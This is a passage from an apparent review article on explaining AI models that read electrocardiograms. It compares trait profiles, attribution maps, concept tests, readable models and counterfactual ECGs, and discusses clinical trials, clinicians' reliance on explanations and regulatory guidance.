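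The ECG-based volumes shared genetic influences with type 2 diabetes and body mass index, whereas the MRI volumes did not. As with AIRE-DM, this suggests that ECG scores contain information about metabolism or body build. For instance, fat between the heart and the electrodes lowers the voltage of the ECG without changing the atrium. Dividing the volumes by body surface area may also explain part of the difference. The network's estimates vary less than real atrial volumes do, so the division may overcorrect for body size and create a link with body mass index. Repeating the comparison without this division would show how much of the link remains.

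## Explanations drawn from the waveform itself

A trait profile links an AI-ECG score to the state of the heart, but it does not show which features of the ECG produced the score. Other methods start from the ECG or the network, and each explains something different.

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Trait profile | Which properties of the heart does the score vary with across patients? |
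| Attribution map | To which parts of this ECG is the score sensitive? |
| Concept test | Does the score rise when the network's internal values move towards a known ECG pattern? |
| Readable model | How does each input contribute to the prediction? |
| Counterfactual ECG | What change to this ECG would raise or lower the score? |

### How attribution maps work

An attribution map is a heatmap that gives every point of an ECG a number for its importance. Gradient methods calculate how much the score would change if the voltage at that point changed slightly. The simplest of them, the saliency map, uses the size of the derivative:

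importance of point *i* = |∂score ÷ ∂*x*ᵢ|

where *x*ᵢ is the voltage at point *i*. SmoothGrad, a variant, adds random noise to the ECG many times and averages the resulting maps, which makes them less speckled.

A derivative describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a network's score rises as the T wave inverts but levels off once the inversion reaches 0.2 mV. In a patient with an inversion of 0.4 mV, making the wave slightly deeper or shallower doesn't change the score. The derivative is therefore zero, and the saliency map leaves the T wave blank even though the inversion caused the high score.

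Integrated gradients solves this problem by starting from a baseline *b*, often a flat line, and changing it gradually into the patient's ECG:

importance of point *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × average derivative along the way

These values add up to the difference between the scores for the ECG and the baseline. But the method can overlook the importance of a missing wave. In atrial fibrillation the P wave is missing, so the trace there may be almost as flat as the baseline, making *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ close to zero. The method then gives that part of the trace almost no importance, even if the missing P wave determined the score.

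Perturbation methods change larger parts of the ECG, for example by replacing one segment at a time with a flat line, and record the effect on the model's score. Shapley sampling changes the segments in many random orders and averages each segment's effect, because the effect of removing the T wave may depend on whether the QRS complex is still there. The altered traces can look unlike any real ECG, so the model's response to them may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones.

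Grad-CAM, a popular method, weights the output of each filter in a late layer of the network by its influence on the score. Late layers have few time points, so the resulting maps are coarse.

### Testing the maps

Researchers often accept a heatmap because it highlights a plausible part of the ECG. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, tested 12 attribution methods more strictly, using 873,710 ECGs from a hospital in Utrecht. They reduced each ten-second ECG to a median beat, a single representative heartbeat constructed by software. They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block. The ten networks for a given diagnosis differed only in their random starting weights. The average AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

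Arends and colleagues first compared maps that different methods produced for the same network and ECG. Maps from closely related methods had correlations of up to 0.96, but correlations between mathematically different families of methods were low. The researchers point out that the methods measure different quantities, so disagreement does not prove any of them wrong. Still, when a study publishes one kind of map, a different method might have produced a very different one.

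Next they compared maps from networks retrained on the same data. The correlation averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. The differences may come from the networks rather than the mapping methods, because equally accurate networks can rely on different features. Either way, a map from one network is weak evidence about which ECG features generally indicate a disease.

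Averaging would make the maps steadier. The Akershus score is the average of five networks, and the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. If the maps of single networks have a correlation of *r*, and all vary equally, the averaged maps of two such groups of five would have a correlation of

5*r* ÷ (1 + 4*r*)

For an *r* of 0.52, this is 0.84. A steadier map is not necessarily a more accurate one, however.

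In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the learned weights of one atrial fibrillation network with random ones, layer by layer. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then lose all resemblance to the original. Most maps did, but those from saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (another gradient method) still correlated somewhat with the originals after all the weights had been replaced.

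Finally, they altered the points that each method ranked as most important. In each of 30 steps, they replaced 1% of the data with values interpolated from neighbouring points, plus a little noise, and measured the AUC again. It fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, about 0.65 for saliency and two other methods, and about 0.75 for most of the rest. For Grad-CAM it was still 0.92, so the network could still perform well without the original data in the regions that Grad-CAM had highlighted.

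SmoothGrad was the best method in two experiments and failed a third. Its consistency across retrained networks is limited evidence in its favour, because a method that always highlighted the QRS complex would be perfectly consistent, and its maps would also not change after the randomisation. The disturbance experiment suggests that SmoothGrad is better than such a method, but disturbing the QRS complex would probably make many of these diagnoses less accurate in any case. Comparing SmoothGrad with a fixed map of the QRS complex would show how much it adds.

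*Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, had favoured saliency maps. It used networks that predicted the height of the P, R or T wave in each lead, so a good map should highlight that wave in that lead. Saliency maps concentrated on the right part of the heartbeat, while most of the other methods, including Grad-CAM, did not. The two studies are compatible because a saliency map can highlight the right wave in a simple task and still contain a pattern unrelated to training.

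Even an accurate map shows only which part of the waveform affected the model's score. Arends and colleagues note that a highlighted T wave could mean the model used the wave's height, its shape, or the QT interval (the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave).

### Six levels of explanation

To compare kinds of explanation, Arends and colleagues propose a scale from 0 to 5:

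| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | The model reports a 97% probability of atrial fibrillation |
| 1 | Localisation | A heatmap marks the P wave in lead V1 |
| 2 | Feature modulation | Shortening the PR interval makes the model more confident that the rhythm is normal |
| 3 | Named features | The model reports a raised ST segment in lead V2 |
| 4 | Causal reasoning | The model explains why a raised ST segment, with opposite changes in other leads, suggests a heart attack |
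| 5 | Expert-level explanation | The model adds the patient's history, the research evidence and the likely course |

They place attribution maps at level 1.

A trait profile does not fit this scale well, because levels 1 to 4 all concern features of the ECG. It is at level 0 if judged by what it reveals about the waveform. Knowing that the Akershus score rises as strain weakens does not show a cardiologist which wave to look at. But a trait profile identifies a state of the heart that a doctor can check with ultrasound, which explanations at levels 1 to 3 do not. The scale also describes explanations of single predictions, whereas a trait profile describes a group, so a correlation of 0.57 with strain cannot explain why a particular patient has a score of 0.8.

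A trait profile should also be more stable than a heatmap because it depends only on the scores. Two retrained networks that rank patients almost identically will have almost the same profile, however much their heatmaps differ. But the profile cannot show that the networks work differently, even if one relies on an artefact.

Concept tests come closer to level 3, because researchers choose a named ECG pattern in advance. The most common version is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Researchers collect ECGs with and without the pattern, record the values inside one layer of the network, and find the direction in which the two groups' values differ. They then calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the model's score for each test ECG. The TCAV score is usually the share of test ECGs for which the model's score would rise, so an irrelevant pattern should have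 a TCAV score of about 0.5.

In *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) applied TCAV to AiTiALVSD, a South Korean network that detects an LVEF of 40% or lower. In the first block of layers, the TCAV score was 0.984 for left bundle branch block, 0.974 for atrial fibrillation and 0.964 for abnormal T waves. If these figures are shares of ECGs, they measure how often the network's score rises with each finding, not by how much, so they do not show that left bundle branch block has the largest effect.

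The same study reports a correlation of −0.78 between the network's score and measured LVEF in 681 patients, although LVEF also defined the training label. The study relates the score to both ECG patterns and an ultrasound measure, but it does not test which of those patterns account for the correlation with LVEF.

### Models built to be readable

Researchers can build a model that people can follow from the start, rather than explain a finished network. One common component is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that can be trained on ECGs without diagnoses. The encoder compresses a heartbeat into a short list of numbers, called features, and the decoder reconstructs the heartbeat from them.

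For each feature, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and the decoder receives a random value drawn from that distribution. Nearby values must therefore produce similar heartbeats, or the reconstruction would be poor. In its basic form, training minimises

reconstruction error + β × Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

where the sum runs over the features. A feature adds nothing to the sum if it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every heartbeat, but it then carries no information either. Any information has a cost, set by β, which encourages the network to use a limited number of features. To find out what a feature means, a researcher varies it, keeps the others fixed and looks at the decoder's output. The T wave might flatten, for example, or the QRS complex might widen.

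In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy this approach loses. They trained an autoencoder on more than three million ECGs from Boston and Brazil. It compressed a median beat from 4,096 numbers to 80 features and rebuilt it with a typical error of 0.006 mV. They then compared six models on three tasks, using the same Boston patients for each.

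| Model | AUC, death within 5 years | AUC, sex | Average error, age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ten-second ECG | 0.87 | 0.94 | 7.5 |
| Neural network, median beat | 0.84 | 0.93 | 7.6 |
| Neural network, rebuilt median beat | 0.81 | 0.90 | 8.3 |
| Small neural network, 80 features | 0.81 | 0.91 | 8.4 |
| Linear model, 80 features | 0.76 | 0.84 | 10.0 |
| SCAN, 80 features | 0.72 | 0.81 | 10.8 |

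For predicting mortality, replacing the full recording with a median beat lowered the AUC by 0.03, probably because a median beat does not show heart rate or irregular beats. Rebuilding the beat from the features removed fine detail and lowered the AUC by another 0.03. Patlatzoglou and colleagues point out that this detail includes pacemaker spikes and muscle noise, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from signals that doctors would not want a model to use.

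The small neural network caused no further drop in AUC, but it is as opaque as the large ones. The linear model adds up the 80 features with fixed weights, so a reader can see what each contributes. It cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature, and the AUC fell by 0.05. More than half of its total loss of 0.11 came before the researchers made the prediction itself readable. Measured from chance (0.50), the linear model lost about 30% of the original network's performance.

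SCAN, the most explainable model, can predict risk from a heartbeat and also draw how a typical heartbeat changes as risk rises. With increasing mortality risk, the QRS complex broadened, the T wave flattened or inverted, abnormal Q waves appeared and the P wave faded. The heart's electrical axis (the average direction of the impulse) also shifted to the left. The axis and the QRS complex changed in the same way with age, so part of this pattern may reflect that older people are more likely to die.

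A trait profile avoids this loss of accuracy because researchers calculate it from the scores of an unchanged network. But unlike the weights of a linear model, the profile does not show how a score was reached. The loss of accuracy might also differ for heart failure, which was not among the three tasks.

### An additive model without an apparent loss

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model*, report a readable model that predicted structural heart disease, which includes valve disease and heart failure, slightly more accurately than a neural network. They used the same Columbia data collection as the Akershus replication. A neural network first estimates the probability of each of 71 standard ECG diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation or an old heart attack. The readable model then combines these probabilities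 with age, sex, atrial and ventricular rates, PR and QT intervals, and QRS duration.

log odds of disease = constant + weighted sum of the 7 variables + *f*₁(*p*₁) + … + *f*₇₁(*p*₇₁)

Each *p* is the probability of one ECG diagnosis, and each *f* is a smooth curve fitted to the data. A reader can plot the curve for atrial fibrillation and see how the predicted risk of structural disease changes with the probability of that diagnosis. In the four curves that Zhou and colleagues show, the risk generally rises as the probability of the diagnosis increases.

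| Model | Inputs | AUC in 5,442 patients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7 variables | 0.748 | 0.736 to 0.760 |
| Logistic regression | 7 variables, 71 probabilities | 0.808 | 0.796 to 0.819 |
| Columbia "mini" neural network | 7 variables, ECG | 0.820 | 0.809 to 0.831 |
| Additive model | 7 variables, 71 probabilities | 0.828 | 0.817 to 0.838 |

The additive model's AUC is only 0.008 higher than the Columbia network's, and the confidence intervals overlap. Zhou and colleagues tested both models on the same patients, so bootstrapping the difference between the AUCs would be a better test than comparing the intervals. The advantage appeared only in men (0.829 against 0.813), while the two models were practically equal in women (0.818 against 0.819).

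The result is stronger evidence of similar accuracy than of superiority, and it applies only to a small version of the Columbia model. A readable model might not match the larger version, which its developers trained on more than a million pairs of examinations.

The additive model is also only partly interpretable. Its curves are easy to plot, but the 71 probabilities come from a large neural network that is as opaque as any other. A probability labelled "thickened left ventricle" may also contain information about age or scar tissue. Several diagnoses overlap too. For example, a high probability of atrial fibrillation implies a low probability of a normal rhythm. The model can divide the effect between two such curves in many ways and still make almost the same predictions, so the shape of a single curve may mean little.

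These design differences help explain why Zhou and colleagues found no loss while Patlatzoglou and colleagues found a large one. A network trained on cardiologists' diagnoses produces the 71 probabilities from full ten-second recordings. The autoencoder derives its features from a single median beat and was trained without diagnoses. A readable model may therefore lose little when its inputs already contain medical knowledge, but much of the complexity then remains hidden in the network that produces those inputs.

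### Counterfactual ECGs

A counterfactual ECG is an altered version of a patient's ECG that the model scores differently. Comparing it with the original shows a change that would raise or lower the score. This kind of explanation is level 2 on the scale of Arends and colleagues.

Changing the voltages directly does not work well. A program can often find a tiny, noise-like change that moves a network's score a long way but means nothing medically. Researchers therefore use a generator, a network trained to produce realistic ECGs from a list of numbers called a code. They search for a code *c* that gives the desired score but keeps the ECG close to the original, for instance by minimising

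(score of *G*(*c*) − target)² + λ × (distance between *G*(*c*) and the original ECG)

where *G*(*c*) is the generated ECG and λ sets how strongly the search penalises departures from the original.

Jang, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework*, tested the idea on eight networks. Six predicted a simple property of the ECG, such as T-wave height or PR-interval length, so the researchers knew how the ECG should change. The generated ECGs changed as expected. For example, the T wave grew when the researchers asked for a higher predicted T wave.

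The other two networks predicted blood potassium and atrial fibrillation. Raising the predicted potassium produced taller, peaked T waves, a longer PR interval and a wider QRS complex, all known effects of high potassium. Raising the probability of atrial fibrillation removed the P wave and made the rhythm irregular. A saliency map for the potassium network highlighted the T wave but did not show whether it should be taller or flatter.

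However, the potassium counterfactuals did not show the slow rhythms that high potassium can also cause. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may produce unrealistic ECGs. Almost all of these researchers work for Medical AI, a South Korean company that develops AI-ECG software, so tests by independent groups would be valuable.

*ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) includes an example of how such errors complicate interpretation. The paper describes free software that runs attribution, concept and counterfactual methods on the same network. In its atrial fibrillation example, four attribution methods highlighted the P wave and two highlighted other regions. The counterfactual raised the network's predicted probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.77, but it also made the heartbeats vary in ways that the disease does not clearly explain.

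The generator can also change several features together because they usually occur together in real ECGs. If a wide QRS complex usually comes with an abnormal T wave, a counterfactual may show both even though the network responds only to the QRS complex. To separate their effects, researchers can make each change alone and recalculate the score. Suppose the original score is 0.10 and the full counterfactual scores 0.60. If widening the QRS complex alone gives 0.55 and changing the T wave alone gives 0.12, the network responds mainly to the QRS complex. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes "sparse" counterfactuals, which alter as little of the recording as possible.

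Most published counterfactuals concern conditions that doctors already recognise on an ECG. Counterfactuals for heart failure are harder to check because there is no agreed list of waveform changes to compare them with. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB*, applied the counterfactual method to AiTiALVSD in one patient with left bundle branch block. They also correlated the network's score with eight standard ECG measurements, including heart rate and QRS duration. These correlations are a step towards checking a counterfactual in real patients, but a counterfactual from one patient cannot show which changes are typical.

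### Combining counterfactuals with a trait profile

A counterfactual shows an ECG change that raises the score but not what the change means for the heart. A trait profile links the score to measures of heart function but doesn't show which ECG change raises it. Combining the two would test whether the waveform change that raises a heart failure score also accompanies weaker strain in real patients.

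*An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published example. The researchers trained a network on 262,554 ECGs from a Swedish region to predict sudden cardiac death within a year, and it reached an AUC of 0.87 in held-out patients. They then used a generative model to change low-risk heartbeats gradually into high-risk ones. In the limb lead aVL, the sharp downward S wave at the end of the QRS complex became a slow, slurred descent, which the researchers had not found described before.

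They next measured this shape in real ECGs. Between the peak of the R wave and the end of the QRS complex, they calculated the average size of the voltage steps,

(|*x*₂ − *x*₁| + |*x*₃ − *x*₂| + … ) ÷ length of the interval

and a similar average for changes in the steps. A slurred descent gives low values. Low values predicted sudden death in Sweden, and the corresponding result in American data was also significant. Both held after adjustment for heart rate, QRS duration and other standard measurements. The result in a smaller Taiwanese dataset pointed the same way but was not significant. The slurred shape therefore predicts risk in real patients and is not merely a product of the generator.

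The evidence linking the slurred shape to scarring in the heart is weaker. Reviewers who did not know the patients' predicted risk examined the available MRI scans and found signs of diffuse scarring more often in the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that scar tissue scatters the electrical impulse and so produces the slurred shape. But they grouped the patients by the network's prediction, not by the shape, so scarring could be associated with high predicted risk for other reasons, such as the left axis deviation that also appeared in the high-risk heartbeats. Comparing scans of patients with and without the slurred shape would test the idea more directly.

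The Akershus team could make that direct comparison with strain:

1. Generate counterfactuals with higher heart failure scores for several hundred low-scoring ECGs, and look for changes that recur.
2. Make each change separately, in both directions, and keep those that move the score by themselves.
3. Write a fixed rule for measuring each remaining change in ordinary ECGs, before looking at any echocardiograms.
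4. Measure it in other patients and correlate it with GLS, with and without adjustment for age, sex and heart rate.
5. Calculate how much the correlation between the score and GLS falls after adjustment for the measured change.

Suppose the recurring change is a flatter T wave, and flatness has a correlation of 0.50 with the score and 0.40 with GLS. The partial correlation between the score and GLS would then be

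(0.57 − 0.50 × 0.40) ÷ √((1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.40²)) = 0.47

T-wave flatness would account for some of the original correlation of 0.57, but most would have to come from other features. Repeating the calculation with several features together would show how much remains unexplained.

The test could also fail, which makes it informative. If the score correlates at 0.57 with GLS and at 0.50 with T-wave flatness, the correlation between flatness and GLS can mathematically be anything from −0.43 to almost 1. The possible results have different meanings:

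| Change raises the score | Change accompanies weaker strain | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The change may account for part of the correlation between the score and strain |
| Yes | No | The network responds to the change, but this does not explain the correlation with strain |
| No | Yes | The change is a sign of weak contraction that the network does not appear to use |

A waveform change that raises the score but isn't associated with weaker strain is not necessarily an error. A broader P wave, for example, might correlate with left atrial volume instead. The researchers should therefore correlate each change with all 15 ultrasound measures. This would show which measures each waveform feature correlates with, and could show whether the score combines separate signs of weak contraction and high filling pressure.

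Even a positive result would not prove that weak contraction causes the waveform change, so repeated examinations during treatment would be useful here too.

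## Using the findings in development, reporting and patient care

A doctor usually interprets one patient's score, and even the correlation of 0.57 between the Akershus score and GLS leaves a wide range of possible strain values for that patient.

### What the score reveals about one patient

Treat 0.57 as an ordinary linear correlation, and assume that GLS has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in hospital patients. Without the score, a doctor can expect 95% of patients to lie within 1.96 × 4 = 7.8 points of the average. With the score, the range around the best estimate is

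±1.96 × 4 × √(1 − 0.57²) = ±6.4 points

so the score narrows the range by only 18%.

If the average GLS is −16%, a patient whose score is one standard deviation above average has an expected GLS of −16 + 0.57 × 4 = −13.7%. The 95% range runs from −20.2%, which is healthy, to −7.3%, which is severely impaired. About one in four patients with this score would have a stronger contraction than the average patient. Narrowing the range to ±3 points would require a correlation of 0.92 rather than 0.57.

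The real relation is curved, so the range is probably narrower at some scores than at others. The Akershus team could measure the range directly by grouping patients with similar scores and reporting the middle 95% of each group's GLS values.

Even a GLS measurement from the same day would not explain the score. A patient with a score of 0.8 and a GLS of −12% may also have atrial fibrillation and an old scar, and the network may have responded to either. Stenhede and colleagues acknowledge that a cohort-level explanation does not fully explain a single prediction and can miss individual failures. A doctor can still use the profile to decide what to measure next. For example, after a high score and a normal ejection fraction, it would make sense to ask for strain and the filling measures.

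### Uses for developers

Developers are in a better position than doctors to use a profile, because they make decisions about the model as a whole.

Developers can use the findings to look for groups of patients in whom the model behaves differently. The curves of median score are more useful for this than the correlations, which can weaken when a group's measurements span a narrow range and don't change when all its scores shift by the same amount. If two groups have different scores at the same LVEF, strain and filling pressure, as may be the case for Black and Asian men at Columbia, developers should use confirmed diagnoses to compare the model's accuracy in those groups.

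A profile can also point to wrong training labels. The Akershus record review found HFpEF, or strong signs of it, in most of the high-scoring patients who had counted as healthy. If the training data contain similar patients, the network learned to give them low scores. Developers could search for patients with a "healthy" label but weak strain, a large atrium and high pulmonary pressure, ask a cardiologist to review their records, and correct any wrong labels.

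Correcting labels this way would add to the label overlap, because the new labels would contain information from the echocardiogram. Developers could avoid part of this problem by using some measures to choose which records to review and keeping others, such as left atrial volume, for the later check. They would also correct labels only for patients whom doctors had sent for echocardiography, a small minority at Akershus.

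Developers can repeat the profile whenever they retrain the model. Two versions may have the same AUC even though the new score correlates more strongly with age and less strongly with strain. Running both versions on the same patients makes small changes detectable. For example, if the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9, a fall in the GLS correlation from 0.57 to 0.52 among 2,899 patients would have a margin of error of about 0.014. New recording equipment is another reason to repeat the profile. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, warn that performance can collapse when a model moves to a hospital with different ECG machines, unless software first converts the recordings to a standard form.

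Stenhede and colleagues have tried only part of this. They found differences between subgroups but did not relabel any records or retrain the model in response, and they left for future work the question of whether trait-based interpretation improves development. In a fair test, two teams would start with the same model and review the same number of patient records. One team would use the profile to choose its records, and the other would use ordinary error analysis. Each team would then retrain its model, and the researchers would compare the two models in new patients.

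### Deciding who needs an echocardiogram first

Stenhede and colleagues also suggest two uses in patient care, neither of which they tested. One is deciding which patients with unexplained breathlessness should have an echocardiogram first.

Imagine a waiting list of 100 breathless patients, 20 of whom have heart failure, at a clinic that examines ten patients a week. In random order, a patient with heart failure is on average in place 50.5, which means waiting about five weeks. If the clinic orders the list by a score with an AUC of 0.86, an average of 14% of the 80 other patients come before any given patient with heart failure. That patient's average place is then

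1 + 9.5 + 0.14 × 80 = 21.7

where 9.5 is the average number of other heart failure patients ahead. The wait falls to about two weeks. The remaining patients move back from place 50.5 to 57.7 on average, a delay of less than a week.

The gain would probably be smaller in practice. The AUC of 0.86 is the Akershus figure for all hospital patients, but breathless patients without heart failure often have lung disease or other illnesses that can also raise the score. With an AUC of 0.75, the average place would be 30.5. Patients with heart failure and a low score might also wait longer than they do now, which the average does not show.

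Related models have had some testing in similar patients. Shaulian and colleagues describe one study of an AI-ECG model for detecting weak pumping in emergency patients with breathlessness, and another in Kenyan outpatient clinics, where a low score was good at ruling out a weak ventricle. A high score is less reliable. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* (Schots, Pizarro and colleagues, 2025) cites a European validation in which only 39.9% of patients with a positive result had a weak ventricle, while 96% of those with a negative result did not.

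Randomised trials of AI-ECG models have had mixed results. In EAGLE, which included 22,641 patients of 120 care teams, alerts led to more echocardiograms in patients with a positive result without substantially increasing the overall number. Schots and colleagues report no significant difference between screening for weak heart muscle and usual care in a trial of 1,203 pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. In a trial of 15,965 hospital patients, doctors received warnings from a model that predicts death, and mortality within 90 days fell from 4.3% to 3.6%, about one fewer death for every 143 patients.

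A trial in patients with breathlessness could randomly assign clinics to order their waiting lists by score or by their usual rules, which often include NT-proBNP. Comparing the score with NT-proBNP is essential because the model was trained partly on that blood test and may add little to it. Every patient should still have an echocardiogram, so that researchers can count the patients with heart failure who were delayed by a low score. The main outcomes should be time to treatment and emergency admissions, since finding more disease does not by itself help patients. Examiners would also need to record strain and filling measures in everyone, because a patient with a high score and a normal LVEF could otherwise be falsely reassured.

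### Monitoring patients on cancer drugs

The other proposal concerns patients on cancer drugs that can damage the heart, such as anthracyclines. Doctors already follow GLS in many of these patients because strain often weakens before LVEF falls. An ECG at every visit would be cheaper than an echocardiogram and could show who needs an echocardiogram early.

The Akershus correlations give this idea little support, because they compare different patients rather than following the same patient over time. Cardiologists commonly treat a relative loss of GLS of more than 15% from the patient's own starting value, such as a fall from −22% to −18.5%, as a warning. But the median Akershus score is low and nearly flat for a GLS stronger than about −18%, so a patient could lose this much strain with hardly any change in score.

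Cancer treatment can change the ECG in other ways. Anaemia and infection make the heart beat faster, vomiting disturbs the salt balance, and some drugs alter repolarisation directly. Any of these might raise the score even if the heart muscle has not changed.

Researchers would therefore first need an observational study in which patients have an ECG and an echocardiogram on the same day, before treatment and every few months during it. They could then test whether a rise in the score accompanies or precedes a loss of strain in the same patient, after accounting for heart rate and blood count. If it does, a randomised trial could compare scheduled echocardiograms with echocardiograms done when the score rises. The trial should count new heart damage in both groups. It should also count interruptions of cancer treatment, because a false alarm could lead doctors to stop a drug the patient needs.

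### How clinicians respond to explanations

Both uses depend on what doctors do with the score, and an explanation can change that for better or worse. Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, asked 87 optometrists how urgently patients with glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, needed to see a specialist. The optometrists were right in 51% of cases without AI advice and 60% with it, while the AI was right in 80%.

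Participants did no better with explanations than with the AI's advice alone. Explanations produced by a separate method after the model was trained made participants more likely to follow wrong recommendations. Both this type of explanation and those from a simple, readable model moved participants' answers closer to the AI's recommendation.

The study's design limits how much we can conclude from these results. Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe it in an earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*. Each participant judged 20 cases, five in each of four conditions: no AI, AI advice alone, advice with the three most important features, and advice with a points-based scorecard. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong in exactly one of every five, so the finding about wrong advice comes from a single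 case per participant in each condition. Everyone also judged the no-AI cases first, so practice may explain some of the gain from 51 to 60%.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) did not find the same effect. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with earlier examples.

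| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates that agreed with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |

The changes in the last column could easily be due to chance. Explanations also had no significant effect on trust. Over-reliance did not become the main problem, since with explanations it was more than twice as common for participants to ignore the model when it did better than them as to follow it when it did worse.

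Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate average effect in either direction.

Wrong advice is harmful even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. A study of explanations therefore needs a group that receives the advice alone. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten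 clinicians followed explained predictions 86% of the time on average, including wrong ones, but that figure alone does not show how much the explanations contributed.

Other experiments have had better results. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites work by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when heatmaps accompanied the AI's output. The radiologists also followed correct predictions and overruled wrong ones more often. Of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 11 reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, though three of those 11 also reported over-reliance or a related bias.

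The kind of explanation may matter. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* describes chest X-ray readers who received explanations they could check against the image. When the AI was wrong, they looked back and forth between its output and the X-ray more often than readers without such explanations. A trait profile also refers to something a doctor can check, but only by ordering an echocardiogram. None of these experiments used a trait profile. A sentence such as "this score follows strain" beside a patient's result could well have the same effect as the glaucoma explanations, because it sounds like a finding about that patient. Researchers could test this by showing cardiologists the same scores with and without the sentence, including enough wrong scores to measure how often the cardiologists accept them.

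### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that thoroughly validating a model, both in the hospital where it was developed and elsewhere, is a more direct way to make it safe than explaining its predictions. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help describe a model's general behaviour, but not that they can justify a single prediction. A user who sees a highlighted region has to guess what the model found there, and tends to assume it was something sensible.

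Cinà and colleagues answer that this objection applies mainly to images, in which a single pixel has no meaning. If a method marks a patient's blood sugar as important, a doctor can judge whether that is plausible. They also argue that developers don't have to choose between validation and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, they often include unrepresentative patients, and many fail. An explanation could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial starts, or discover that a model gives worse results for one group of patients.

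An ECG is closer to an image than to a list of blood tests, because a single voltage means little. Tests of attribution maps give further reason for caution. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore have the better case on heatmaps for individual ECGs. Their objection hardly affects trait profiles, which describe a model's general behaviour using measures that cardiologists understand.

The evidence also supports the case for validation. The Taiwanese mortality warnings appear to have saved lives, even though the model was trained to predict death and not a particular disease. None of the explanation studies described here measured deaths or hospital admissions. An ordinary accuracy check in a subgroup revealed the South Korean network's false alarms in patients with left bundle branch block.

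Validation covers only the subgroups that someone chooses to check, and if the label is faulty, it can miss errors the model learned from that label. If doctors rarely diagnose HFpEF in a certain group, a model that also misses it there will look accurate. A profile that shows low scores despite high filling pressure in that group could reveal the problem. Profiles can miss other problems, though, since a network that responds to a hospital's recording equipment could still have a plausible profile. Developers should use a profile to find questions for validation, not as a substitute for it.

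### What regulators ask

The United States and the European Union both regulate AI-ECG software for diagnosis as a medical device. Schots and colleagues explain that it needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation before its maker can sell it in the EU, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it in the United States.

The FDA published its main guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, as a draft in January 2025. In early 2026 the final version was on the agency's lower-priority "B-list" of planned guidance. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the guidance encourages developers to describe the model's design openly, test it in representative groups of patients, address bias early, and monitor performance after the product goes on sale.

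Trait profile curves for men, women and different ethnic groups could form part of the evidence on bias, and a profile made before launch would give a baseline for later monitoring. A profile would not describe the network's design or show how often its results are right, so it could not replace accuracy figures for the intended use.

The profile may be most useful for checking model updates. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a maker describes future changes to a model and the tests each new version must pass. A maker could include a limit in such a plan, for example that no main correlation may fall by more than 0.05 in a fixed set of patients. The plan would still need accuracy requirements, because a model can keep its profile and become worse at identifying heart failure.

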